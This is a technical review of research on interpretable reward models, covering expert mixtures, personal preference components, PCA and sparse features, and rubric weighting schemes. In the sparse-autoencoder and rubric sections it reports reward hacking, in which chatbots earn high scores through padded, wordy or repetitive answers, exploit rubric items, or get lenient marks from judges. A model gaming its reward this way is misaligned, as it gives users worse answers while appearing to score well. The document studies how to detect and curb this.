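On a larger and more varied set of preference data, Wang and colleagues trained 20 experts and had a language model describe the prompts that each one received. The descriptions include competitive mathematics problems and requests for code or summaries. With the penalties, experts were on average 15.13 points more accurate on their own prompts than the average expert was. In the conventional mixture, the difference was 0.09 points. The penalties lowered overall accuracy by about one point, to 83.78%.

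The descriptions fit only moderately well. A second language model judged whether new prompts matched each description, and the correlation between its judgments and the routing weights averaged 0.38, up from 0.29 without the penalties. Three experts had descriptions about harmful or illegal requests, and the routing weights of two of them had a correlation of 0.96. The correlation penalty does not prevent such duplicates, because it is based on the experts' scores and not on when the router uses them.

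Five annotators with advanced training in computer science or linguistics rated five randomly chosen experts per model on a scale from 1 to 5. For each expert, they saw the ten prompts with the highest weights. They found the prompts significantly more coherent with the penalties than without (p < 0.05). They also rated the written descriptions higher, but that difference was not significant.

Even a perfect description would leave out which responses an expert rewards. The router's only input is the prompt, so "asks to solve a competitive mathematics problem" describes when an expert is used, but not whether the expert scores short proofs above long ones, or confident answers above cautious ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit. In Monster-Treasure, by contrast, a component's name identifies what earns the reward.

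The experts were nevertheless useful for adapting a reward model to new preferences. Wang and colleagues froze the experts and retrained only the router, using 50 examples of a preference for a particular quality, such as humor or scientific rigor. Average accuracy across seven such qualities rose by 25.81 points, from 46.3% to 72.1%, compared with a gain of 9.57 points for the conventional mixture. A smaller gain would be expected from duplicated experts, because reweighting experts that all rank responses the same way cannot change the ranking.

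The advantage depends on the training data. When Wang and colleagues trained the experts on a different dataset, the penalties still led to a larger gain, but the final accuracies were almost equal, at 79.2% with the penalties and 78.7% without. It is also not always clear why the adapted model works. After adaptation to "innovativeness", the weight that rose most belonged to an expert for questions with a factual error or an absurd premise. Few readers would have predicted this link from the label, though Wang and colleagues consider such links plausible.

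### A personal component with no measurable effect

People disagree about which answers are good, so another natural decomposition separates what a population shares from what is particular to each person. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, start from a reward basis, a small set of reward directions shared by all users. The directions are the K columns of a matrix V, and user u has a list of weights w_u, one for each column. Eldagla and colleagues split those weights into a shared part w̄ and a personal part δ_u:

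r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)·V(w̄ + δ_u) = e(x, y)·Vw̄ + e(x, y)·Vδ_u.

The two terms on the right are the shared and personal components of the user's reward.

The rewards alone do not determine this split, because adding the same vector to every personal component δ_u and subtracting it from the shared component w̄ leaves every user's reward unchanged. Training therefore penalizes the size of both components, with a penalty 1,000 times stronger on the personal one. At the best fit, the average personal component is a thousandth of the shared one, so the shared component contains nearly everything that users have in common.

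One can test whether the personal component is trivial by setting it to zero and checking whether predictions get worse. Eldagla and colleagues did this on Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences from five countries, using 200 users with a median of 225 pairs each. Accuracy on new pairs changed by −0.0007 ± 0.0019, which is indistinguishable from zero. The full model was about 3 percentage points more accurate than the reward model it was built on, and all of that gain came from the shared component.

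Eldagla and colleagues checked whether their method could have hidden a real effect. Removing the penalty on the personal component made no difference, nor did restricting the test to the users with the most data. They also froze the shared part and fitted only δ_u for 60 new users. With 5 pairs per user, accuracy was 1.2 points lower than with the shared direction alone, and with 50 pairs it was 0.5 points lower.

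The result was similar on PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics with people from 75 countries. A person's own direction predicted their choices about as well as another person's direction did. PRISM has roughly a tenth as much data per user, so this null result is weaker evidence. Other methods also perform poorly on PRISM. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) tested three earlier kinds of personalized reward model on it in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*. Accuracies were between 54% and 58%, compared with 50% for guessing, though the task was harder because they had kept only pairs on which several automatic judges disagreed. Ryan and colleagues point to two difficulties: each person supplies few pairs, and a choice between two responses doesn't reveal the reason for it.

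A null result could mean that the method cannot detect personal preferences, so Eldagla and colleagues tested it on users with planted preferences. They created 60 artificial users who liked and disliked different qualities and who disagreed about which response was better in 37% of the pairs. A single direction fitted to everyone was right 52% of the time, compared with 91% for directions fitted to each user. They then planted opposite preferences in two groups of PRISM users by altering the real embeddings. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83% with the same number of pairs per user.

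These controls show that the method can detect strong personal preferences. The planted signal on PRISM was half as large as the typical difference between two responses' embeddings. If such differences were spread evenly over the embeddings' 4,096 dimensions, the typical difference along any one direction would be 1/64 of the total length, and the planted preference would be about 32 times larger than that. Eldagla and colleagues report no results for weaker signals, and they say their controls do not rule out weaker preferences or ones that the embeddings encode differently.

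The large gains from retraining Wang and colleagues' router don't necessarily conflict with these null results, because they came from preferences that the dataset's designers had defined one quality at a time, and often from preferences opposed to the usual ones. When Wang and colleagues adapted to individual users instead, the gain was 2.47 points, and those users were also simulated. A set of components could represent clear-cut preferences well and still not help with real people, whose differences, as recorded in a few hundred choices, may be too small or too irregular.

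### When the model ignores the user variable

A personal component can also become zero because of how the model learns. Variational preference learning (VPL) replaces the list of weights with a user variable z. An encoder network maps a user's past choices to a probability distribution over z, and a decoder network scores a response given the prompt and z. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalizes the encoder when its distribution differs from a fixed bell curve shared by all users.

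Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that the encoder often ends up producing the same distribution for every user. This is posterior collapse, a failure long known in variational autoencoders. They attribute it to two causes. First, the decoder receives the full text of the prompt and response, so it can predict most choices without z. Second, past choices are noisy and hard to summarize, so z is unreliable early in training and the decoder learns to ignore it. A user-specific z then brings no benefit but still incurs the penalty, so the encoder stops producing one. This loop resembles the one in the grid world, where a component without reward gives its policy nothing to learn from.

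A weaker penalty does not solve the problem. On data with four types of user, VPL collapsed at all three penalty strengths that Kim and Kim tried, which differed by a factor of 100. On data with two types, it collapsed at the weakest penalty and not at the middle one. The decoder's ability to work without z therefore seems to matter more than the penalty for using it.

Kim and Kim's remedy starts from a simple test. For each user, they create an imaginary opposite by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in every pair. If the encoder gives both the same z, it has learned nothing about what the user likes. In runs that did not collapse, the average of z changed sign after the swap and its spread stayed the same. They turned this observation into three changes:

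1. A guidance loss rewards the encoder for reversing the average of z and keeping its spread when the choices are swapped.
2. A further network turns the bell curve into a more flexible distribution. It receives separately the information that reverses under a swap and the information that does not.
3. The decoder uses z to rescale and shift the embedding of each response, so that z can influence the score directly.

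The table gives results for the larger of the two language models. A dimension of z is active if its average varies noticeably between users.

| Data | Accuracy without z | Accuracy with VPL | Accuracy with swap guidance | Active dimensions, VPL | Active dimensions, swap guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two user types | 62.59% | 62.66% | 63.71% | 91% | 97% |
| Four user types | 57.40% | 57.14% | 62.21% | 0% | 96% |

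With four types, VPL is no better than a model without z, and swap guidance adds about 5 points. With two types, 91% of VPL's dimensions were active, yet its accuracy was almost the same as without z. The user variable varied but did little to help predict choices. Counting active dimensions therefore detects a component that is the same for everyone but misses one that varies without being informative.

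The guidance loss did not prevent collapse by itself. In tests on the four-type data with the larger model, adding only this loss left no dimensions active, and accuracy was 57.18%. Adding only the flexible distribution left 11% of dimensions active, with 59.10% accuracy, and adding both left 94% active, with 62.14% accuracy. One reason the loss was not enough alone may be that it depends on the angle between the two averages and hardly at all on their size, so a tiny z that reverses direction satisfies it almost as well as a large one.

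The experiments used simulated users, each of whom chose between responses according to GPT-4's scores for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following or truthfulness. The results show that training can lose a personal component that the data support. They don't show that Eldagla and colleagues' null result had the same cause, and Eldagla and colleagues' success with planted preferences suggests that it didn't. The results also don't show that the dimensions of z have separate meanings. Two or three numbers are enough to distinguish four types of user, so if 96% of the dimensions are active, many of them must repeat or mix the same information.

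### Why a single basis column has no fixed meaning

If a personal component does carry information, one would like to read it: this user cares twice as much about helpfulness as about humor. A reward basis with unrestricted weights doesn't allow this. For any invertible K × K matrix R, one can replace V with VR and every list of weights w with R⁻¹w. The user's direction stays the same, because

(VR)(R⁻¹w) = Vw.

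Suppose the columns of V are a direction h for helpfulness and a direction m for humor, and a user has weights 2 and 1, so the user's direction is 2h + m. The columns h + m and h − m with weights 1.5 and 0.5 give the same direction, because 1.5(h + m) + 0.5(h − m) = 2h + m. Every user's weights can be converted this way, so both bases make identical predictions for everyone. The penalties in Eldagla and colleagues' method depend only on Vw̄ and Vδ_u, so they are also the same for both bases.

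The same freedom can turn a duplicate component into an empty one. If both columns equal v and a user has weights ½ and ½, the user's direction is v. Subtracting the first column from the second gives the columns v and 0, and weights of 1 and ½ again produce v. The equal split and the all-in-one split therefore describe the same model. Because the number of non-zero columns can differ between such descriptions, one has to count the independent directions that the users' rewards span instead.

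Eldagla and colleagues respond by interpreting only quantities that R cannot change, mainly the shared direction Vw̄ and each user's complete direction. When they need separate axes, they compute them from the personal directions.

They build on an earlier method, low-rank reward modeling (LoRe), which requires each user's weights to be non-negative and add up to 1. Every user's direction is then a weighted average of the columns of R, so the columns must surround all the users. This rules out most choices of R but doesn't always leave only one. For example, if there are two columns and all the users lie near the midpoint between them, one can move the columns further apart and adjust the weights without changing anyone's reward.

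The restriction also makes it harder to represent disagreement. With one column, every user has a weight of 1, so all users get the same reward. On the artificial users with opposing tastes, LoRe with one column was right 51% of the time, while Eldagla and colleagues' method was right 89% of the time because it allows negative weights. LoRe needed two columns to reach 89%, since a direction v and its opposite −v can represent liking and disliking. These columns are perfectly negatively correlated, so a penalty on squared correlation, such as the one in Wang and colleagues' mixture, would be as large as for two identical columns, even though LoRe needs both.

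Eldagla and colleagues also found a collapse caused by the data. LoRe's published code formatted rejected responses as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, but left preferred responses as ordinary text, so the model could identify the preferred response from the punctuation alone. Accuracy on new pairs was about 98%, and every column of the basis converged on a single direction that detected the formatting. When the researchers corrected the error, accuracy fell to about 59% and the columns no longer converged. High accuracy can therefore be a sign that one feature explains every choice and leaves nothing for the other components to represent.

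### Do right angles separate preferences?

One way to choose a basis is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to it, and so on. Luo, Yang and colleagues (*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, 2025) subtract the rejected response's embedding from the preferred response's embedding in each pair and apply PCA to the differences. They treat each resulting direction as a component of reward.

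PCA removes most of the freedom to choose R, because it fixes the directions apart from their signs, as long as no two have the same variance. The components can't be duplicates, since they are at right angles and their scores are uncorrelated on the data used to find them. They can still be trivial with respect to preferences. An embedding with 4,096 dimensions yields up to 4,096 components, however many kinds of preference there are, and responses may differ greatly along a direction that has no effect on which one people prefer.

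Luo and colleagues argue mathematically that preference learning and PCA favor similar directions, though they call the relationship approximate. Their argument assumes that the differences z have an average of zero, which causes two problems. First, for small values of t, log σ(t) is approximately −log 2 + t/2 − t²/8. With t = w·z, averaging over the pairs removes the middle term, and the last term makes the objective larger when the variance along w is smaller. Among directions of equal length, the approximate objective is therefore highest where the variance is lowest, whereas PCA selects the directions with the highest variance. Second, subtracting the average discards the simplest evidence of what people prefer, which is the average difference between preferred and rejected responses.

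The case for the method therefore depends on its results. Luo and colleagues took the 100 components with the most variance and tested them on several qualities, using two reward models. For the smaller model, the table shows the best component for each of four qualities and compares it with an ordinary single reward trained on the same data.

| Quality | Single reward | Best component | Which component |
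|---|---|---|---|
| User-friendliness | 50.6% | 79.8% | 9 (tied with 26) |
| Humor and entertainment | 69.0% | 96.4% | 9 |
| Narrative and storytelling | 66.2% | 82.5% | 12 |
| Linguistic creativity | 81.7% | 88.5% | 12 |

Choosing the best of 100 components on the test data inflates the scores. With a little over 80 test examples per quality, the best of 100 components that predicted at random would still be right about 64% of the time. The scores in the table are well above that, so some components carry information about these qualities. However, the components don't match the qualities one to one. Component 9 was best for both user-friendliness and humor, and with the larger reward model, the component with the most variance was best for safety, reasoning, ordinary chat and scientific rigor.

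The directions should not be expected to match real preferences, which need not be at right angles to each other. If helpful responses also tend to be safe, the direction of greatest variation will combine helpfulness and safety, and the next may contrast them. Even when two directions are at right angles, their scores need not be independent on other data. In Eldagla and colleagues' experiments on Community Alignment, the shared direction was almost at right angles to the original reward model's direction, with a cosine of 0.05, but their scores had a correlation of 0.75.

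### Do sparse features have separate meanings?

A sparse autoencoder takes a different approach. It rewrites an embedding as a sum of a few features chosen from a large dictionary. Beigi and colleagues apply one to a reward model that they have reconstructed by comparing a chatbot's responses before and after training on human feedback. Because the final score is a weighted sum of the embedding, it becomes a sum over features:

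R(x, y) ≈ ω₁f₁(x, y) + … + ω_M f_M(x, y) + c.

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i in the response, and ωᵢ is the fixed amount of reward that each unit of strength adds or removes. Only a few features are active in any one response, so a person can read the score as a short list of contributions. The features describe the response as well as the prompt, so they come closer to showing what the reward model rewards than the labels on Wang and colleagues' experts do.

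Training penalizes features that are active too rarely, to avoid empty components. Like the balance penalty, this ensures that features are used, but not that they matter to the score. A feature could be active in a tenth of all responses but barely affect the score because its ωᵢ is close to zero. Multiplying each feature's typical variation by ωᵢ would reveal such features.

Sparsity doesn't prevent duplicates either. Beigi and colleagues looked for features behind reward hacking, where a chatbot earns high scores without giving better answers. For a chatbot that had learned to write needlessly long responses, they found 22 features in four groups: wordy elaboration (8 features), repetition (6), unnecessary caveats (5) and padding with lists (3). The groups are easy to understand, but a reader who saw only one of the eight wordiness features would underestimate how much the model rewards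 wordiness.

The feature names should be read with some caution. Beigi and colleagues selected features that were unusually strong in 100 to 500 known examples of hacking, then asked GPT-4o to summarize the passages from those examples in which each feature was strongest. Since all the passages came from hacked responses, a summary was likely to mention hacking even if the feature also responded to other things elsewhere. Checking the names against passages from ordinary responses would be a fairer test.

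There is better evidence that the selected features matter as a group. For overlong responses, their combined contribution ranked a hacked response above a normal one 88% of the time, compared with 79% for length alone. In a separate test with a known true reward, Beigi and colleagues retrained the chatbot with a penalty on the hacking features. The gap between the score it was trained on and the true reward fell from 1.86 to 0.41, and the true reward rose from 3.52 to 4.38.

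## What do the criteria ask of rewards made from written rubrics?

A written rubric avoids the problem of naming learned components, because each component begins as a sentence. A person or a language model writes a list of items for a prompt, such as "states the typical age range", and gives each item a weight. Another language model, the judge, marks whether a response meets each item. The usual reward, as in *Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), is the weighted share of items met:

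R = (w₁s₁ + … + w_K s_K) / (w₁ + … + w_K),

where s_k is 1 if the response meets item k and 0 if it doesn't. Each item's share of this sum is a component, and anyone can read what it rewards. The set of items can still fail both criteria. An item that every response meets does not help to choose between responses, and two items that responses always meet together count one quality twice. Independence here means low correlation between the items' marks across responses.

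### Items that every response meets

Most of the methods below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) to train a chatbot, which writes several responses to each prompt. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely.

Suppose a rubric gives 3 points for clear language, 1 for the correct age range and 1 for explaining the cause, and that all three responses in a group use clear language.

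| Response meets | Reward | Advantage | Reward without the clarity item | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity, age range, cause | 1.0 | 1.22 | 1.0 | 1.22 |
| Clarity, age range | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Clarity | 0.6 | −1.22 | 0 | −1.22 |

The clarity item has most of the weight but no effect on training. Item k moves a response's reward away from the group's average in proportion to w_k(s_k − s̄_k), where s̄_k is the group's average mark on that item. This is zero when all the marks are equal. In versions of GRPO that skip the division by the standard deviation, the constant item shrinks every advantage because its weight stays in the reward's denominator, but it still cannot change the order of the responses.

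A scorecard explaining the middle response's reward would attribute three of the four points to clear language, but a reward difference explanation comparing two of these responses would correctly show zero for clarity.

Rubric items commonly have the same mark for every response in a group. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) found this for between 52% and 81% of items, depending on the dataset and the model. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), when all responses in a group received equal scores, it was almost always because every response met every item. The judge can also be at fault. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes "vacuous credit", where judges give high marks to responses that lack the required content.

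Deleting every constant item would be a mistake, because a safety item that all responses meet today will create a difference in reward as soon as one response fails it.

### Items that repeat one another

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a 16-item rubric for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow. One item requires the response to note that the injury is less common after age 5. Another requires it to explain the sharp decline after about age 5, and a third requires a section titled "Upper Age Limit" that repeats the point. *ARCO* (2026) shows a more extreme case, a generated rubric with seven identical items. It also shows a rubric with seven wordings of one theme.

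Correlation between items can also come from the judge. In a halo effect, a good impression on one item raises the marks on others. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) therefore has its language-model judges mark one item at a time in its main runs. Yang and colleagues instead have the judge mark the whole rubric in one call. The problem may be no worse than with human raters. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared scores on two sets of essays and found that no language-model judge showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected of two human raters.

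Judges that separate rubric items well can still group them differently. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), experts' marks for a summary's coherence and relevance tended to correlate, as did their marks for consistency and fluency. Two language-model judges separated the four qualities about as sharply as the experts did, but their marks showed a different pattern of correlations. A measured correlation between items therefore describes how one judge scored them on one set of responses.

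### Splitting broad items and filtering repeated ones

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems while the rubric is being written. The method starts with eight sample responses to a prompt. If more than two of them meet an item, a language model splits it into narrower items. One filter removes items that favor a weaker model's responses over a stronger model's, and another removes items that largely overlap with existing ones. The process stops after 15 rejected proposals. On one benchmark, it expanded the average rubric from 7.4 items to about 20.

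The table shows how often GPT-4o picked the correct response from a pair when using each kind of rubric. JudgeBench has 350 difficult pairs, and Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) has about 10,200 pairs labeled by people.

| Rubric | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Written with sample responses | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| Split and filtered, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% |
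| Split and filtered, weights from a language model | 72.4% | 72.6% |
| Split and filtered, whitened weights | 73.3% | 73.7% |

A carelessly written rubric did worse than no rubric, so readable items don't guarantee a useful reward. Splitting and filtering helped on both benchmarks, although the comparison doesn't separate their effects. Whitened weights scored 2.5 to 3.3 points higher than equal weights. Their lead over weights from a language model was smaller, about three pairs on JudgeBench.

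Shen and colleagues warn that splitting can produce items that track quirks of the eight samples instead of lasting preferences. The filter based on model strength can also remove good items, for example if people prefer the weaker model's caution. Shen and colleagues recommend turning the filter off in such cases.

### What whitened weights do to a correlated pair

Whitening transforms correlated scores into uncorrelated ones with equal variance. Shen and colleagues use it to set the weights:

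w ∝ Σ^(−1/2)·1,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the items' scores and 1 is a list of ones.

For example, three items A, B and C might have scores standardized to a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.9 between A and B and no correlation between C and either of them. Σ scales the common direction of A and B by 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, so the formula gives each a weight of 1/√1.9 = 0.73. C keeps a weight of 1. Together, A and B get 1.45 of the total weight of 2.45, or 59%.

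| Weights | A | B | C | A and B's share of the weight | A and B's share of the reward's variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 79% |
| Whitened, Σ^(−1/2)·1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1 | 59% | 67% |
| Full inverse, Σ^(−1)·1 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1 | 51% | 51% |

If A and B are nearly the same item, their combined share should be close to 50%. Whitening moves it only about halfway there, and a higher correlation would barely help, since the share approaches 58.6% as the correlation approaches 1. As the last column shows, whitening turns the three items into three uncorrelated scores and counts each equally, so A and B still supply two of the three. With seven near-copies of one item and a single different item, whitening would reduce the copies' share from 88% to 73%.

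The full inverse does better here, but it assumes that all three items are equally good at separating better responses from worse ones. Shen and colleagues derive an upper bound on the judge's error rate, and the weights that minimize this bound are proportional to Σ^(−1)μ, where μ measures how well each item separates responses. Without labeled preferences μ is unknown, so they assume that the useful signal is spread evenly over the whitened scores. In this example, their weights would be optimal if A and B each separated responses 1.38 times as well as C. The remaining double counting is therefore justified only if the correlated items are also better at separating responses.

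### Weights from variation and correlation

*MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from a different group of researchers, computes weights anew for each group of responses. The judge compares every pair of responses on every item, which gives each response a win rate per item. An item's weight is proportional to

σ_k · Σ(1 − ρ_kl), summed over all other items l,

where σ_k is the spread of its win rates and ρ_kl is its correlation with item l. The spread corresponds to non-triviality and the sum to independence. A constant item has no spread and gets zero weight.

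With equal spreads, A and B in the example would each get a weight of 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 and C would get 1 + 1 = 2, so A and B together would have 52% of the total weight. *MatrixReward* then blends these weights with the importance weights written into the rubric. If all the importance weights are equal, the formula uses only the weights from the data.

Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, averaged 63.0 on four benchmarks when trained with this method, compared with 60.2 when trained with only the importance weights. But the correlations come from only eight responses. In groups that small, two unrelated items would show a correlation beyond ±0.4 about a third of the time, so some of the adjustments reflect chance.

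Weighting rubric items by variation alone is riskier. POW3R, an earlier method, gives more weight to items whose marks vary most within a group. Yazdani and colleagues found that it raised the share of rubric items met by 0.9 points. But when Yang and colleagues had a stronger judge grade answers to unfamiliar medical questions, POW3R scored 27.0%, below the 28.2% for training without it. Yang and colleagues suggest that the items whose marks vary most may be the ones the chatbot is learning to exploit.

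### Items as test questions

Yazdani and colleagues instead borrow item response theory, which testing organizations use to score exams. Each item has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, and a response of quality z meets it with probability

P = Φ(a(z − b)),

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. At z = b the probability is 50%, and a larger a makes it rise more steeply around that point. A network predicts a and b from the item's text and keeps learning from new marks. The reward is the value of z that best explains all of a response's marks, combined with a prior that favors average quality.

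This reward is not a weighted sum, so a constant item does not necessarily cancel. Meeting it adds the same evidence to every response, but how much that changes the best estimate of z depends on the response's other marks.

The main model, Qwen3.5-4B, met 75.1% of rubric items, up from 73.4% under ordinary GRPO. With two other models, the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 percentage points. Each condition had only one training run.

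Discrimination addresses non-triviality, but the method does little about duplicates. It assumes that marks are independent once the response's quality is known, so it counts two copies of an item as two pieces of evidence. Yazdani and colleagues checked this assumption and found that the remaining dependence was mainly between items with similar wording.

The theory also treats correlation in the opposite way from whitening. It assumes that all items measure one underlying quality, so an item's agreement with the others counts as evidence that it measures that quality well. If fitted to the three-item example without constraints, such a model would treat A and B as measures of quality and C as irrelevant. Yazdani and colleagues reduce this effect by pulling every item's discrimination toward 1.

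### Dropping near-duplicates together

Yang and colleagues keep the weights unchanged and remove a random subset of items at each training step, so that the chatbot cannot rely on any one item. Near-duplicates undermine this because a requirement still counts if any copy of it remains. If each item has a 50% chance of removal, both copies of a repeated requirement disappear only 25% of the time, and all three copies of a tripled one only 12.5% of the time. Block dropout groups items with similar text and removes each group as a unit, which raises both figures to 50%.

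The stronger judge scored the models on research questions outside the training data. Late in training, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 50.4% without dropout and 57.4% when Yang and colleagues removed about half of the items independently. Block dropout added another 1.5 points. Its reported advantage over independent dropout ranged from 0.8 to 2.8 points across two subjects and three model sizes.

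The largest of these gains is the least certain. It comes from a medical comparison that ran each method twice. In the reported pair of runs, block dropout scored 25.9% and independent dropout 23.1%, but in the earlier pair they scored 25.1% and 26.2%. The two independent-dropout runs differed by 3.1 points, which is more than any of the reported gains. The other five comparisons all favor block dropout, and that consistency is better evidence than the size of any one gain.

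Block dropout doesn't remove double counting from the average reward, because a requirement that appears three times still counts three times whenever its block is kept. Dropout makes the repeated reward less reliable, which can discourage shortcuts but doesn't correct the balance between qualities.

### Do decorrelated scores remain readable?

Whitening can change an item's weight or replace its score. Shen, Qiu and colleagues change only the weights, so the scorecard still lists each original sentence with its own score. However, an item's weight no longer reflects only its importance, because adding a similar item to the rubric lowers its weight.

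The formula can even make a weight negative. Suppose one item requires a cause, another requires a treatment, and a broad item requires both. If 90% of responses give the cause and 90% give the treatment, independently of each other, the whitened weights on standardized scores are about 1.5, 1.5 and −0.4. A response would then lose points for meeting the broad item. Shen, Qiu and colleagues define weights as non-negative, but their formula does not ensure this. Their published procedure also keeps a broad item on the list after splitting it, so it relies on the redundancy filter to avoid this case.

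Replacing the scores with whitened versions makes them harder to interpret. In the earlier example, the whitened version of A is 1.94A − 1.22B. This score goes down when a response meets B, so calling it "A" would be misleading.

*Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) limits the mixing with residual whitening, which puts the scores in order and keeps from each one only the part that cannot be predicted from the earlier ones. A stays as it is, and B becomes (B − 0.9A)/0.44, which can be read as "what B adds to A". This reading depends on the order, because starting with B would leave B intact and turn A into the remainder. With equal weights, the whitened scores add up to −1.06A + 2.29B + C, so meeting A lowers the reward if B stays the same. This happens whenever the correlation between A and B exceeds about 0.71. Xia and colleagues apply the method to broad groups of items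 chosen to be relatively independent, which makes such high correlations less likely.

Residual whitening proved useful as a diagnostic. Xia and colleagues sorted the items for ordinary chat into five groups, such as factual reliability and communication style. During training, the total reward rose and the communication style score stayed flat, but the whitened score for communication style clearly fell. They traced the decline to long, padded responses and confirmed it with the original items about conciseness, whose scores also fell.

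The training results show the effects of grouping and whitening separately. Standardizing each group's score and averaging the groups with equal weight, regardless of how many items each contained, raised the late-training average on a chat benchmark from 67.4 to 72.5. Adding a score from an ordinary preference-based reward model raised it to 78.1, and then whitening the combined scores raised it to 79.6.

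The rewards in *MatrixReward* and item response theory are harder to read for another reason: they are not sums of item scores, so a reader cannot attribute a fixed number of points to each item. *MatrixReward* compares each response with the best and worst results observed on every item. This scored 63.0, while adding the win rates with the same weights scored 59.8. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) locates the weakness of rubric rewards in combining the separate items into a judgment of quality.

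### Should correlated items each keep their full weight?

Fu and colleagues keep similar items in their rubrics. They have a language model write items in five roles, including a user, a subject expert and an educator, and delete only exact duplicates. They argue that if much the same item is written independently in several roles, it is probably important, and merging the versions would reduce its influence. Their rubrics clearly outperformed those written from a single viewpoint, but that comparison doesn't show whether keeping near-duplicates helped.

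The argument is weaker when the same language model is used for every role, since a tendency of that model can produce the same agreement. Rubric writers can also express importance directly by giving one item a larger weight, and readers can see and question that choice more easily than repetition across several items.

Rubric items can be correlated without meaning the same thing, which is a better reason for caution. For example, accurate medical answers may also tend to include advice on when to see a doctor, because careful responses do both. The error bound in *Rethinking Rubric Generation* penalizes items whose *mistakes* are correlated, but in practice the method estimates Σ from the scores. It therefore lowers the weight of items that agree because they correctly identify good responses, as well as items that share mistakes.

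The correlation may also disappear once training begins. A chatbot rewarded mainly for accuracy could learn to leave out the advice about seeing a doctor, much as the model trained by Xia and colleagues became less concise while its total reward rose. Grimm and Singh's definition of independence suggests a more direct test, which is to train on one item alone and check whether responses still meet the other. If they do, a single weight for the two is reasonable. Otherwise, each item preserves something that the other does not, even if their scores agreed closely at the start.
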